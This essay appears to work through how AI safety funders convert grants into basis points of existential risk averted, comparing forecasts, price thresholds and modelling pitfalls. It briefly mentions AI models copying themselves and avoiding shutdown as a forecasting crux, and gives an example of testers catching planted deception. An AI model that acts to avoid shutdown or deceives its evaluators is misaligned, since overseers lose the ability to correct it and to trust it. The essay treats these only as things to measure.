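Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when it will be decades before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Participants offered more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for replies to written comments and forgetting the arguments in the meantime. Selection may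 also matter, since 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A follow-up in 2023 addressed some of these complaints. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports on 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

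Suppose a result would reduce AI risk by 1% in relative terms, and a grant makes that result 5 percentage points more likely.

| Forecasters | AI risk by 2100 | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1.9 |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 15 |
| Worried experts, 2023 | 20% | 100 |

The 2022 figures are for extinction and the 2023 figures are for existential catastrophe, but that difference can't explain a spread of more than 160 times. Much of the spread comes from timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median year in which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

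Waiting won't settle the argument soon. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected learning the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

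#### Who has been more accurate about AI?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had expected too little. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models in fact reached on three standard tests:

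| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave the true outcomes two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But one wave of progress drove all three test scores, so this counts as little more than one observation. A funder who began with equal trust in the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would have an average of 1.7%. Trusting the experts three times as much would raise it only to 2.3%, and even that assumes that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* concludes that no existing forecast looks reliable, partly because there is no good data on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones.

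Forecasts this small are also sensitive to wording. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A staff member thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would transform the estimates. This sensitivity is a serious worry for a funder asking about differences of a tenth of a percentage point.

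The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months before. Because opinion can shift within months, a funder should collect the forecasts with and without a research result from the same people on the same day. Otherwise, a general shift in opinion could be larger than the difference the funder wants to measure.

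The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a later round, with questions on whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The answers need careful interpretation, because such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from just over a tenth of people to most of them, and humanity could recover. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts for an AI catastrophe of this size were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts, four to six times their medians for extinction from AI.

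### What a funder could record now

A funder could check several parts of a conversion factor within a few years by writing down forecasts before deciding on each grant, but can't check the whole factor.

| Record before the decision | Check later |
|---|---|
| Chance of a precisely defined result by a set date, with and without the grant | Whether the result appeared, for both funded and rejected applicants |
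| Every applicant's score, and which close decisions a lottery settled | Who does safety research three years on |
| Chance that a named developer uses the result | The developer's system cards and staff |
| A measurable change that the result should bring about | The same measurement at the set date |
| Existential risk with and without the result | Whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would |

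The first row requires data from many grants. If a funder estimates that each of 100 projects has a 15% chance of success and only five succeed, the funder has been too optimistic. Showing that grants raise the chance of success from 10% to 15% is much harder. Even if a lottery decided who got the money, it would take about 680 funded and 680 unfunded applications. Few funders see that many similar applications, so they would have to agree on definitions and pool their records.

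For the last row, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers a format to copy. Anyone on this public forecasting site can estimate the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, then estimate it again assuming that each of four earlier events does or doesn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking such forecasts as questions resolve in 2030, to see whether people change their estimates by as much as they predicted.

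A predicted fall from 10% to 9.9% would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes of opinion, so the fourth row is the more useful test. For example, a funder might record a prediction that a new method will raise the share of planted deception that testers catch from 50% to 70% by 2029. If developers adopt the method and testers still catch 50%, the funder should lower the number of microdooms it assigns to similar work.

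## What price per basis point do funders accept?

Even with a sound forecast, a funder needs a funding bar to decide whether to make a grant. The bar is the highest cost per basis point at which a grant is still worth making. The examples so far have used $100 million, but published figures run from about $5 million to $70 billion. Suppose the funder accepts the less hopeful of the two estimates for the deception tool, $208 million per basis point. That is about forty times the lowest published figure and far less than the highest.

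### Three questions in one unit

People quote dollars per basis point in answer to three different questions. NunoSempere suspects that mixing them up has led to inflated valuations of projects:

- What is a basis point worth? Multiply the lives it saves in expectation by what people would pay for a life.
- What price would beat global health charities? Multiply the same lives by the roughly $5,000 that the best of those charities need to save one.
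- What do the best available grants cost? That depends on which projects exist and how much money there is for them.

Cutting extinction risk by one basis point saves, in expectation, 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If each life is valued at $10 million, that is worth $8 trillion, or about a month of the world's output. If health charities can save a life for $5,000, cutting the risk saves lives for less money than they do as long as a basis point costs under $4 billion. A funder who can buy the same basis point for $50 million has no reason to pay either amount.

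Counting future people makes both figures useless as prices. SoGive calculated that if the future could hold 5 × 10^55 beings, its own standard of £5,000 per life would imply paying £2.5 × 10^55 per basis point, but there is at most about £10^14 of money in the world.

NunoSempere uses headphones as an analogy. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in better mood and productivity, and that would have been a fair price if there were no other way to get one. But excellent headphones cost less than $500.

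To see what this means for grants, suppose a funder has $600 million and a choice of three groups of projects.

| Projects | Cost per basis point | Room for money | Basis points if fully funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $20M | $200M | 10 |
| Good | $80M | $400M | 5 |
| Mediocre | $250M | $1B | 4 |

If the funder spends the $600 million on the best projects first, it averts 15 basis points, and the highest price it accepts is $80 million per basis point. A funder who accepts anything under $4 billion per basis point because it beats health charities has no reason to reject the mediocre projects. If those apply first, the same $600 million averts 2.4 basis points.

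So NunoSempere is right that only the cost of the best grants can set a bar among AI safety grants. But the argument depends on a budget that good projects could easily use up. With $2 billion, the funder in the example pays for everything in the table and has $400 million left. The funder must then choose between saving the money and giving it to another cause, so the comparison with health charities matters again. NunoSempere concedes in a footnote that money may not be what limits the field.

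To find out what the best grants cost per basis point, a funder needs the conversion factor, which is the number in dispute. People often answer a different question, perhaps because it only requires multiplying 800,000 by $5,000.

The value of a basis point still matters to governments. A government whose alternative is to leave the money with taxpayers can reasonably value a life at $10 million, which makes it worth spending $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. In October 2025, a reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000) criticised a paper for using that value, because the best health charities save lives about 2,000 times more cheaply. That is a good objection for a donor who could fund either those charities or AI safety.

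### Prices that beat other charities

A reader called Khorton gave the simplest health comparison in reply to Zhang's 2021 question about the price of a basis point. Reducing the risk of death for seven billion people by 0.0001 saves 700,000 lives in expectation, which would cost $3.5 billion at $5,000 per life. Khorton deliberately excluded future generations.

NunoSempere answered "upwards of $70B" at the time. This figure adds up the benefit over all future years, for a constant population *N*, a payment of *X* per person and a discount rate *d*:

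price = 0.0001 × N × X / d

With 7 billion people, $5,000 per life saved and 5% a year, the result is $70 billion. But the formula counts the $5,000 again every year, although that sum saves a whole life. If a saved life lasts another 40 years, each year of life costs $125 and the price drops to $1.75 billion, half of Khorton's.

Rethink Priorities made a more careful comparison in 2023, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Its benchmark is 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or $667 million per basis point. At that price, existential risk work does ten times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. By the same model, the two would be equally cost-effective at roughly $5 billion to $7 billion per basis point.

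The price a funder should accept depends heavily on which charity they use for comparison. Open Philanthropy's first bar was cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, according to its *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. If a charity eight times as good as cash saves a life for $4,250, an estimate from the 2021 thread, then cash costs $34,000 per life, and averting a basis point of risk is a better buy than cash at any price up to $27 billion. Campaigns to get hens out of cages are much harder to beat. If hens matter as much as Rethink Priorities estimates, a project has to avert a basis point for around $100 million to do as well, which is also the usual bar for AI safety.

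The funding threshold for health charities also changes over time. GiveWell, which evaluates these charities, last revised its threshold in November 2025, to eight times its benchmark. Whenever health grants must save lives at a lower cost, the equivalent price per basis point falls too.

### What the next grant costs

People usually quote Zhang's own answer as $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. It was really a set of rules:

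- At about $100 million, fund the project if the estimate is resilient, meaning that more study is unlikely to change it much.
- At about $300 million, lean towards funding it if it can't wait.
- At about $1 billion, lean against funding it now, but pay for research and early work.
- Far above $10 billion, don't fund it, and mostly don't research it either.

Zhang worked backwards from one unnamed project that people had once thought too weak to fund but had come to support, then adjusted the result for possible bias towards that project and for money that might arrive later. A friend got a slightly lower figure by dividing all the available funds by the remaining risk and then allowing for the difference between marginal and average projects.

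A reader asked whether the same ratio applied to small grants, such as $100,000 for 0.1 microdoom. Zhang said yes, but doubted that anyone could make a resilient estimate of such a small change, and pointed out that the time spent finding and checking a grant is expensive. If the checks cost $20,000, the total price is $120 million per basis point.

Other people in the thread used different methods.

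One reader first thought $100 million could comfortably buy a basis point, then imagined taking that money away from existing work to get one. That seemed a bad trade, so the reader lowered the figure to $50 million, or $25 million for especially well-directed money. Anyone setting a maximum price could try this test, because people tend to name a higher price when they imagine buying something than when they imagine giving something up for it.

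A second reader put the figure at $1 billion. This reader thought existing grants were far cheaper but could not expand much without getting worse, and that the community lacked other things more than money.

A third reader assumed the community had $50 billion and guessed that existential risk would be 10% with all of it, 10.13% with $2 billion less, and 17% with none. On these guesses, the last $2 billion averts 13 basis points of risk at $154 million each, while the whole $50 billion averts 700 at $71 million each. The marginal basis point therefore costs about twice as much as the average one.

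The person who calculated the range of $34 million to $340 million said it was the wrong method. It relied on a guess by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mostly on AI risk, was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Saving 800,000 lives at $4,250 each costs $3.4 billion, and dividing that by 100 and by 10 gives the range. The calculation can't show whether the Long-Term Future Fund is cost-effective, because it assumes the fund's cost-effectiveness.

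In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off the cuff, that there were more reasons to think averting risk costs more than to think it costs less, and that other people should not build a literature or large decisions on them. SoGive quoted the warning but still took the median of the published answers, about $1 billion, as its tentative standard. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished document by Thomas Kwa that derives prices for many kinds of charitable work from Zhang's.

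Even if funders agreed on a bar, it would often fail to settle whether to fund a project. A Rethink Priorities researcher estimated that a project to scale up food production quickly in a nuclear winter would cost $260 million per basis point, which is below a bar of $500 million. But the 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, which included almost every bar anyone had proposed.

### Why Cotra's figure was so high

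The most quoted price from a large funder is $20 billion per basis point, or $200 trillion per world saved. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave the $200 trillion figure in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The estimate came from a "last dollar" project. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation gives away does the least good, so it should fund everything that does better than that dollar and save the rest of its money.

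To put a value on the last dollar, Cotra looked for something that could absorb billions at a steady rate of return, as cash transfers do in global health. The choice fell on research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, for example broad-spectrum vaccines and rapid detection. The world would probably develop these abilities eventually. Money would bring them forward by some months or a year and remove part of the biological risk in between. Suppose that $10 billion brings them forward by one year, that the biological risk in that year is one basis point, and that the new abilities would halve it. The money then averts half a basis point, which works out at $20 billion each. (These inputs are invented, since Cotra gave only the result.)

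Zhang found the figure baffling because it was so far from Open Philanthropy's actual spending. Another reader pointed out that Cotra had meant it as a conservative lower bound on what money can achieve. The transcript supports this reading, since Cotra expected the foundation to spread its money over several areas and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective than the estimate for biosecurity. The aim was to find out whether a foundation could spend all its money on the long-term future at a reasonable return.

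A funder who treats $20 billion per basis point as a bar assumes that the last dollar has no better use, which Cotra did not believe. Spending at that price also doesn't clearly beat giving to health charities. Zhang calculated that it comes to $25,000 per present life saved, about five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. It looks like a good buy only to people who give weight to future generations.

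Cotra also expected good opportunities in AI safety to be most common five to ten years before AI transforms the economy. Before then, few people would be available to fund, and afterwards other funders would move in. If so, the right funding bar changes from year to year, and a price from 2021 is a poor guide to grants in 2026.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025), described its bar for catastrophic-risk grants by rank rather than by price. According to its *glossary of terms*, written under the old name, staff sort recommended grants into five tiers, and tier 5 is the lowest they are open to funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates, according to a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, but the comment doesn't give a price.

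### Two outer limits

NunoSempere tried to derive limits from first principles so that a funder could at least recognise the extremes. The work appeared in July 2026, but SoGive commissioned it years earlier, and its inputs date from then.

The lower limit is the price funders would pay per basis point if they spent all their money and brought existential risk to zero. NunoSempere put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The geometric means of those ranges are $6.7 billion and about 1,450 basis points, which gives $4.6 million per basis point. NunoSempere's simulation has a median of $4.2 million and a mean of $5.4 million, and the mean is the headline figure. Funders who always pay less than this price can't run out of money before eliminating the risk, so they should eagerly fund any project below it.

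This limit is higher for people who think the total risk is lower, because they see fewer basis points to buy. Someone who puts the risk at 20% gets a limit of $3.4 million per basis point, while someone who puts it at 0.38% gets $176 million. The two may well still agree about a given project, because the test can be stated without basis points. A project passes if the share of the total risk it removes is larger than its share of the money spent. One that costs $67 million, or 1% of the money, has to remove at least 1% of the risk, however large the risk is.

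The upper limit comes from the largest effort NunoSempere thinks humanity could make against a threat like AI. In that scenario, 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. Taking the geometric mean of each range again gives 32 million people working for 16 years at $63,000 a year, which costs about $32 trillion. That is $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points, close to the "~$3B" that NunoSempere reports.

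NunoSempere admits that what humanity could afford doesn't logically limit what a small donor can pay, but treats any price above that amount as a sign of gross inefficiency. The limit depends on the starting risk. If the same effort eliminated a 10% risk, each basis point would cost $32 billion.

The $5.4 million figure is a mean, while the $3 billion upper limit is a median. The mean upper limit is $6.6 billion. The type of average matters when a funder compares an uncertain grant with a bar. Suppose a kind of grant is equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 billion per basis point. The average of those prices is $505 million. But $1 billion spent on such grants would avert either 100 basis points or one, an average of 50.5, which works out to about $20 million per basis point. A funder who wants to avert as much risk as possible in expectation should compare the $20 million with the bar.

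Few real decisions fall outside these limits of $5.4 million and $3 billion per basis point. Both main estimates for the deception tool fall between them, as do both estimates for the undergraduate stipends in the CAIS models, which are about $16 million on Jurkovic's logarithmic model and $830 million on the Pennsylvania student's calculator. In that range, NunoSempere would use the field-wide benchmark, which has a median of $27 million. Only the most optimistic estimate for the tool grant, $1.3 million, is below the lower limit.

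### The figures side by side

| Cost per basis point | Who and when | Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4M | NunoSempere, published 2026 | All the money divided by all the risk | Best grants (ambitious limit) |
| $25M–$50M | Forum reader, 2021 | Intuition, tested by imagining the reverse trade | Best grants |
| $34M–$340M | Forum reader, 2021 | Health price divided by Todd's 10 to 100 | Best grants |
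| $100M–$1B | Zhang, 2021 | Backwards from one unnamed project | Best grants |
| $154M | Forum reader, 2021 | Guessed rise in risk if $2 billion vanished | Best grants |
| $667M | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Ten times as good as malaria nets | Beating health charities |
| $1B | Forum reader, 2021 | Intuition | Best grants |
| £750M (about $1B) | SoGive, after the 2022 warning | Median of earlier answers | Mixed |
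| $3B | NunoSempere, published 2026 | Largest effort humanity could make | Best grants (weak limit) |
| $3.5B | Khorton, 2021 | $5,000 per present life | Beating health charities |
| $20B | Cotra, 2021 | Biosecurity research that could absorb billions | Best grants (conservative floor on what money achieves) |
| $70B or more | NunoSempere, 2021 | $5,000 per person per year, discounted | Beating health charities |

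The highest price in the table is about 13,000 times the lowest. The 2021 answers about the best grants, excluding Cotra's floor, differ by only a factor of 40, from $25 million to $1 billion, so much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The closer agreement among the 2021 answers isn't strong evidence that they're right, because the respondents belonged to one small community, could read each other's answers and relied mainly on intuition.

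A bar also works only with estimates made in the same way. If a funder's model overstates every project's risk reduction tenfold, its ranking is still correct, but the funder will approve far too many projects if it borrows a bar from someone with a sounder model. Funders can more safely set a bar by running their past grants through their own model and finding the price per basis point of the weakest grant they were glad to make.

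### A fund built around the bar

In 2022 Zhang proposed a "0.01% Fund" for projects that could each cut existential risk by more than one basis point if everything went well, at $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, including the value of people's time. Applicants would have to support this claim with a numerical model. The fund would give a project $30,000 to $10 million to get started if the model was consistent and had no obvious flaws, and if the project carried no very large risk of harm. Projects that did well could then go to larger funders. Zhang hoped that a clear target would make applicants more ambitious and that the fund's staff would become good at judging the models.

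Zhang also worried that the fund might back projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths" on paper. If it supports 200 projects, each with a claimed reduction of ten basis points, the claims add up to 2,000 basis points, more than the 1,667 in Ord's estimate of all existential risk this century. Some of this is harmless, because the claims assume that everything goes well. If each project has a 5% chance of that, the expected total is 100 basis points.

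Selecting projects by their estimated cost makes the problem worse. Suppose 300 projects each have a true cost of $1 billion per basis point. A third of the applicants estimate this correctly, a third estimate ten times too high, and a third estimate ten times too low. If the bar is $100 million per basis point, only the 100 underestimated projects pass, and each actually costs ten times the bar.

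Zhang thought people overstated this worry. Zhang argued that assessors would improve with practice, that early grants are small enough for some waste to be tolerable, and that people who argue in words make the same mistake, except that nobody can add up their claims. The third argument is good. The second depends on later funders doing their own calculations, but they may well trust the applicant's because the fund gave early support.

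By September 2022, Zhang had no real plans to start the fund. Zhang thought a one-basis-point target might be less useful in AI safety and AI governance, so the fund would have concentrated on areas with more strategic clarity.

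## Why do the estimates differ by factors of thousands?

A funder who has set a cost-effectiveness bar still has to choose which estimate to compare with it. In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, one extra career in AI safety averts 49.6 microdooms. The inputs to the 2026 calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* give 0.019 microdooms, or 0.027 if doubling effort cuts the risk by 7% instead of 5%. At the example price of $1 million per microdoom, Jurkovic's figure would justify spending almost $50 million on one career, and the calculator's figure would justify about $19,000.

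Both models multiply a handful of numbers, so we can work out how much of the gap comes from each.

### Splitting the gap into three factors

Both results have the form

risk averted = D × s × c / ln 2

where *D* is the absolute fall in risk when total effort doubles, *s* is the person's share of total effort, and *c* is the counterfactual share. Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.69, converts a small share into a fraction of a doubling. For example, adding 1% to the field's effort is about 0.0144 of a doubling.

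| Factor | Jurkovic | Calculator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, in percentage points | 1.2 | 0.038 (0.053 at 7%) | 32 (23) |
| s | 1/350 | 1.7/15,000 | 25 |
| c | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied | | | 2,700 (1,900) |

The two models' results differ by a factor of about 2,600, slightly less than the table's 2,700, because in the calculator the first part of a doubling achieves more than the last part. Even if the models agreed on what a doubling achieves, the other two factors would still make their results differ 84-fold.

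### Which of these are disagreements about the world?

Some of the gap comes from a mistake, and some from the estimates being for different people or different years. To separate these causes, the table starts with the calculator's 0.019 and changes one input at a time, with each row keeping the changes above it.

| Change | Microdooms | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | – |
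| Starting risk of 25% instead of 0.75% | 0.63 | Mistaken citation |
| Average researcher instead of a beginner | 1.3 | Different person |
| Nobody else would have filled the job | 4.4 | Different question |
| Works for as long as the rest of the field | 17 | Definition, and a belief about when AI arrives |
| Field of 350 people instead of 1,100 | 53 | Mostly a different date |

The largest factor in the gap is the starting risk, and it disappears when the calculation uses the 25% that Samotsvety (2022) actually published. A doubling then removes 1.25 percentage points of risk, almost the same as Jurkovic's 1.2. The 25% is the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe comes before such AI exists. The Samotsvety member who noticed the error pointed out that the student's 0.75% was below the lowest individual forecast in the group. This member's separate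 estimate came out in about the same range as the calculator with the correct figures.

Believing 0.75% still isn't absurd, since it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, but someone who really believes 0.75% does disagree with Jurkovic about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried experts and sceptics, whose estimates of 20% and 0.12% would put them 170 times apart on this factor.

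People may also mean different things by the starting risk. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, an earlier online calculator, has users enter the total risk given all the safety work that people will do. Jurkovic instead compares the ideal workforce with no workforce at all. If the risk is 30% without any safety work and 20% with all the work people will do, a 5% relative cut removes 1.5 percentage points from the first and 1 point from the second. This difference is small compared with the others, but easy to avoid by asking forecasters which risk they mean.

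The estimates assume different newcomers to the field. Jurkovic assumes someone as productive as its average member, while the calculator assumes a fresh graduate whose 3.6 years of work count as 1.7. Neither assumption is wrong, but something like the graduate suits a student choosing a career and not a funder hiring an experienced researcher.

**Replaceability.** Jurkovic estimates the effect of adding one person to the field, while the student estimates the effect of one person taking a job that somebody else might have filled, so their answers don't necessarily conflict.

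How often somebody else would have filled the job is a factual question, but there is little evidence on it. The student cites figures from MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, as a sign that a replacement isn't guaranteed. Applications grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows 1.25-fold. But more applicants per job would normally make each hire easier to replace, so the figures support that conclusion only if most of the extra applicants can't do the work.

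The estimates differ partly because they treat working time differently. The calculator's field total is 15,000 quality-adjusted years, which is what 1,100 average people would produce in 13.6 years. In the calculator, the new researcher works for only 3.6 years, until AI reaches human level around 2033. Jurkovic's formula has no dates, so the newcomer counts as one person out of 350.

The estimates differ partly because some divide by all the work and others by the present workforce, and partly because they assume different arrival dates for advanced AI. With the superforecasters' later date, around 2040, the same graduate would produce roughly 7 adjusted years instead of 1.7. Short timelines reduce both the length of a career and the total work it is divided by, so a model that adjusts only one will give the wrong share.

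The estimates use different figures for the size of the field. Jurkovic's 350 is from 2023, while the 1,100 is from 2025 and includes non-technical staff. Replacing 1,100 with 350 brings the calculator's result to 53 microdooms. The remaining difference from 49.6 comes from the slightly larger cut per doubling and the calculator's uneven doublings.

Correcting one input reduces the gap from a factor of 2,600 to about 80, and most of the remaining gap exists because the estimates are for different people, jobs or years. The two models give similar estimates of what safety research achieves, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both figures for a doubling are guesses.

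### How wide guesses compound

One person's estimates can also span a very wide range. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a deliberate underestimate of one life saved per year of work and a median estimate of one life saved per five minutes. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, these differ by a factor of 24,000.

Ranges like this come from multiplying uncertain numbers. Suppose a grant's effect is the product of four independent factors, and the funder is 90% sure that each factor is between a tenth of the best guess and ten times it. Suppose each factor is also lognormally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a guess is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

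When independent factors multiply, the variances of their logarithms add. If each of *k* factors has a 90% range from a tenth of its best guess to ten times it, the 90% range for their product runs from the best guess divided by 10^√k to the best guess multiplied by 10^√k. With four factors and a best guess of 1 microdoom, that range is 0.01 to 100 microdooms, a 10,000-fold spread. Multiplying the four low ends together and the four high ends together would give a wider range of 0.0001 to 10,000 microdooms.

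If factors are independent and lognormal, their product always has a wider range, in proportional terms, than any single factor. The product's range is narrower than the worst and best cases suggest, but NunoSempere misleadingly advises estimators not to worry much about getting narrow ranges, on the grounds that multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one.

In NunoSempere's own benchmark for the AI safety community, for example, the range for risk removed spans a factor of 200, headcount a factor of 33, and salaries and career lengths a little over 2 each. Treating all four as lognormal gives a roughly 640-fold range for the cost per basis point, close to the 700-fold range in the published simulation.

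A funder can use the same arithmetic to decide which input to study. Knowing exactly how much risk the community had removed would reduce the spread from 640 to 40. Knowing the exact headcount would reduce it only to about 230, but the headcount is the only one of the two that anyone can count.

### Which average does a funder need?

With ranges this wide, two people can run the same simulation and report very different averages. The grants that might cost either $10 million or $1 billion per basis point looked far too expensive when the funder averaged those costs. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Over many such projects, the cost is $100 per life, but averaging the three possible costs per life gives about $3,400, which is 34 times too high.

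*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* (EdoArad, 2023) explains that when an effect X is positive and uncertain, the average of 1/X is always larger than 1 divided by the average of X. For lognormal quantities, the difference grows rapidly as the uncertainty increases.

The difference is enormous in NunoSempere's results. The last column of this table shows $1 million divided by the average number of basis points of existential risk that $1 million averts.

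| NunoSempere's threshold | Mean cost per basis point | Median cost | Cost implied by mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money divided by all the risk | $5.4M | $4.2M | $3.5M |
| AI safety community benchmark | $93.8B | $26.7M | $7.4M |
| Largest effort humanity could make | $6.6B | $3.2B | $1.5B |

In the benchmark simulation, the mean cost is $93.8 billion per basis point, about 13,000 times the $7.4 million implied by the same simulation's mean yield of 0.136 basis points per $1 million. At the higher figure, safety research would cost more than even the $70 billion that NunoSempere named in 2021. At the lower figure, it would cost far less than a threshold of $100 million.

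The mean cost is so high because of rare draws in which the community has achieved practically nothing. One draw in a million at $94 quadrillion per basis point would by itself produce a mean of $94 billion. The standard deviation, about $70 trillion, is 750 times the mean, which also suggests that a few draws dominate it. Those draws barely matter to a funder, because $1 million achieves almost nothing whether it averts a billionth of a basis point or a trillionth.

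A risk-neutral funder, one who cares only about the expected number of basis points averted, should use the figure based on the mean yield, $7.4 million per basis point. With a fixed budget of $10 million, the expected reduction is 10 × 0.136, or 1.36 basis points. Using the median yield would give 0.37, which is too low by a factor of 3.6 because the median does not reflect how large the best outcomes are.

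#### When the cost is uncertain too

The choice is harder if the funder doesn't know what the project will cost. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) argue in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* that health economists should divide mean cost by mean effect. They found that averaging the ratios instead was internally inconsistent and could lead to inefficient choices.

A reader of EdoArad's post offered an apparent counterexample. A donor can give $100 to a charity that buys bed nets at $1 each, or to one that will pay either $0.50 or $1.50 per net with equal probability. The average price is the same, but the second charity buys 133 nets on average and the first buys 100. Another reader resolved this by treating the donor's $100 as a fixed cost and the nets as the effect, in which case both methods favour the second charity.

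The average effect per dollar can differ from the expected effect divided by the expected cost when the funder's spending can vary. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of costing $1 million and averting one microdoom, and a 90% chance of costing $100 million and causing one. The average of microdooms averted per $1 million is 0.091, but the project causes 0.8 microdooms on average. A funder who promises to finish a project whatever it costs should divide the expected effect by the expected cost. Most grants are for a fixed sum, so this problem seldom arises.

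Cost per basis point also fails when a grant might achieve nothing. The deception tool has a 40% chance of never being finished, in which case its cost per basis point is infinite, and so is the mean. If a grant might do harm, some of the costs per basis point are negative and averaging them makes no sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in a comment on the student's calculator that it is very hard to have an effect near zero, because even nonsense does harm by distracting people. Basis points per dollar avoids these problems because gains, losses and zeros can all be averaged.

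#### Does backing many projects help?

A reader of *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* distinguished two reasons for not knowing how many lives a project will save. If the results vary by chance, backing many projects lets the successes make up for the failures. If the project always saves the same number of lives but nobody knows that number, repeating it doesn't help.

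The uncertainty in NunoSempere's benchmark is mostly shared across grants. If technical safety research has done almost nothing about existential risk, a hundred grants for similar research will probably all achieve little. This correlation doesn't change the expected total, so a risk-neutral funder should still use the mean yield. But a funder who wants a good chance of achieving something should also consider the simulated median, which is 0.037 basis points per $1 million, about a quarter of the mean.

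#### The same trap in the starting risk

The choice of average can also change the probability of catastrophe used in a model. *Dissolving AI Risk* combined many uncertain estimates of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe and took the geometric mean of the results, which was about 1.6%. A commenter questioned whether that is the right probability to bet on, since the analysis also found a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%.

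The objection is a good one. The 7.6% figure alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, so the mean must be well above 1.6%. For someone unsure which of several risk estimates is correct, the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of those estimates. A funder who used 1.6% would understate every project's effect by a factor of at least 1.7.

### Extreme draws and linked guesses

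In the example with four lognormal factors, the median is 1 microdoom but the mean is 50. The true value has only an 8% chance of exceeding the mean, and the top 1% of draws contributes about two thirds of the mean. If an analyst discarded the top 5% of draws as implausible, the mean would fall below 7.

Rethink Priorities found the same pattern even in its less speculative projects. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on its charts but still accounted for much of the expected value. Its modellers concluded that the limits people place on their uncertainty can matter a great deal, though people often choose them somewhat arbitrarily.

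Some extreme draws are impossible. If a funder guesses a 10% chance that a developer adopts a tool, and allows for an error of ten times either way, a lognormal distribution puts 5% of the draws above 100%. For probabilities, NunoSempere recommends the beta distribution, which can't go above 100%, but the funder still has to decide how likely the high values are.

The calculation also assumed that the four guesses are independent, as Rethink Priorities' simulation does. Its modellers say this may be false, because the quantities themselves may be linked or people's uncertainty about them may be. For instance, the number of farmed shrimp may be related to the proportion that a welfare campaign can reach. In AI safety, somebody who is too hopeful about whether developers will adopt a method may also be too hopeful about whether it works.

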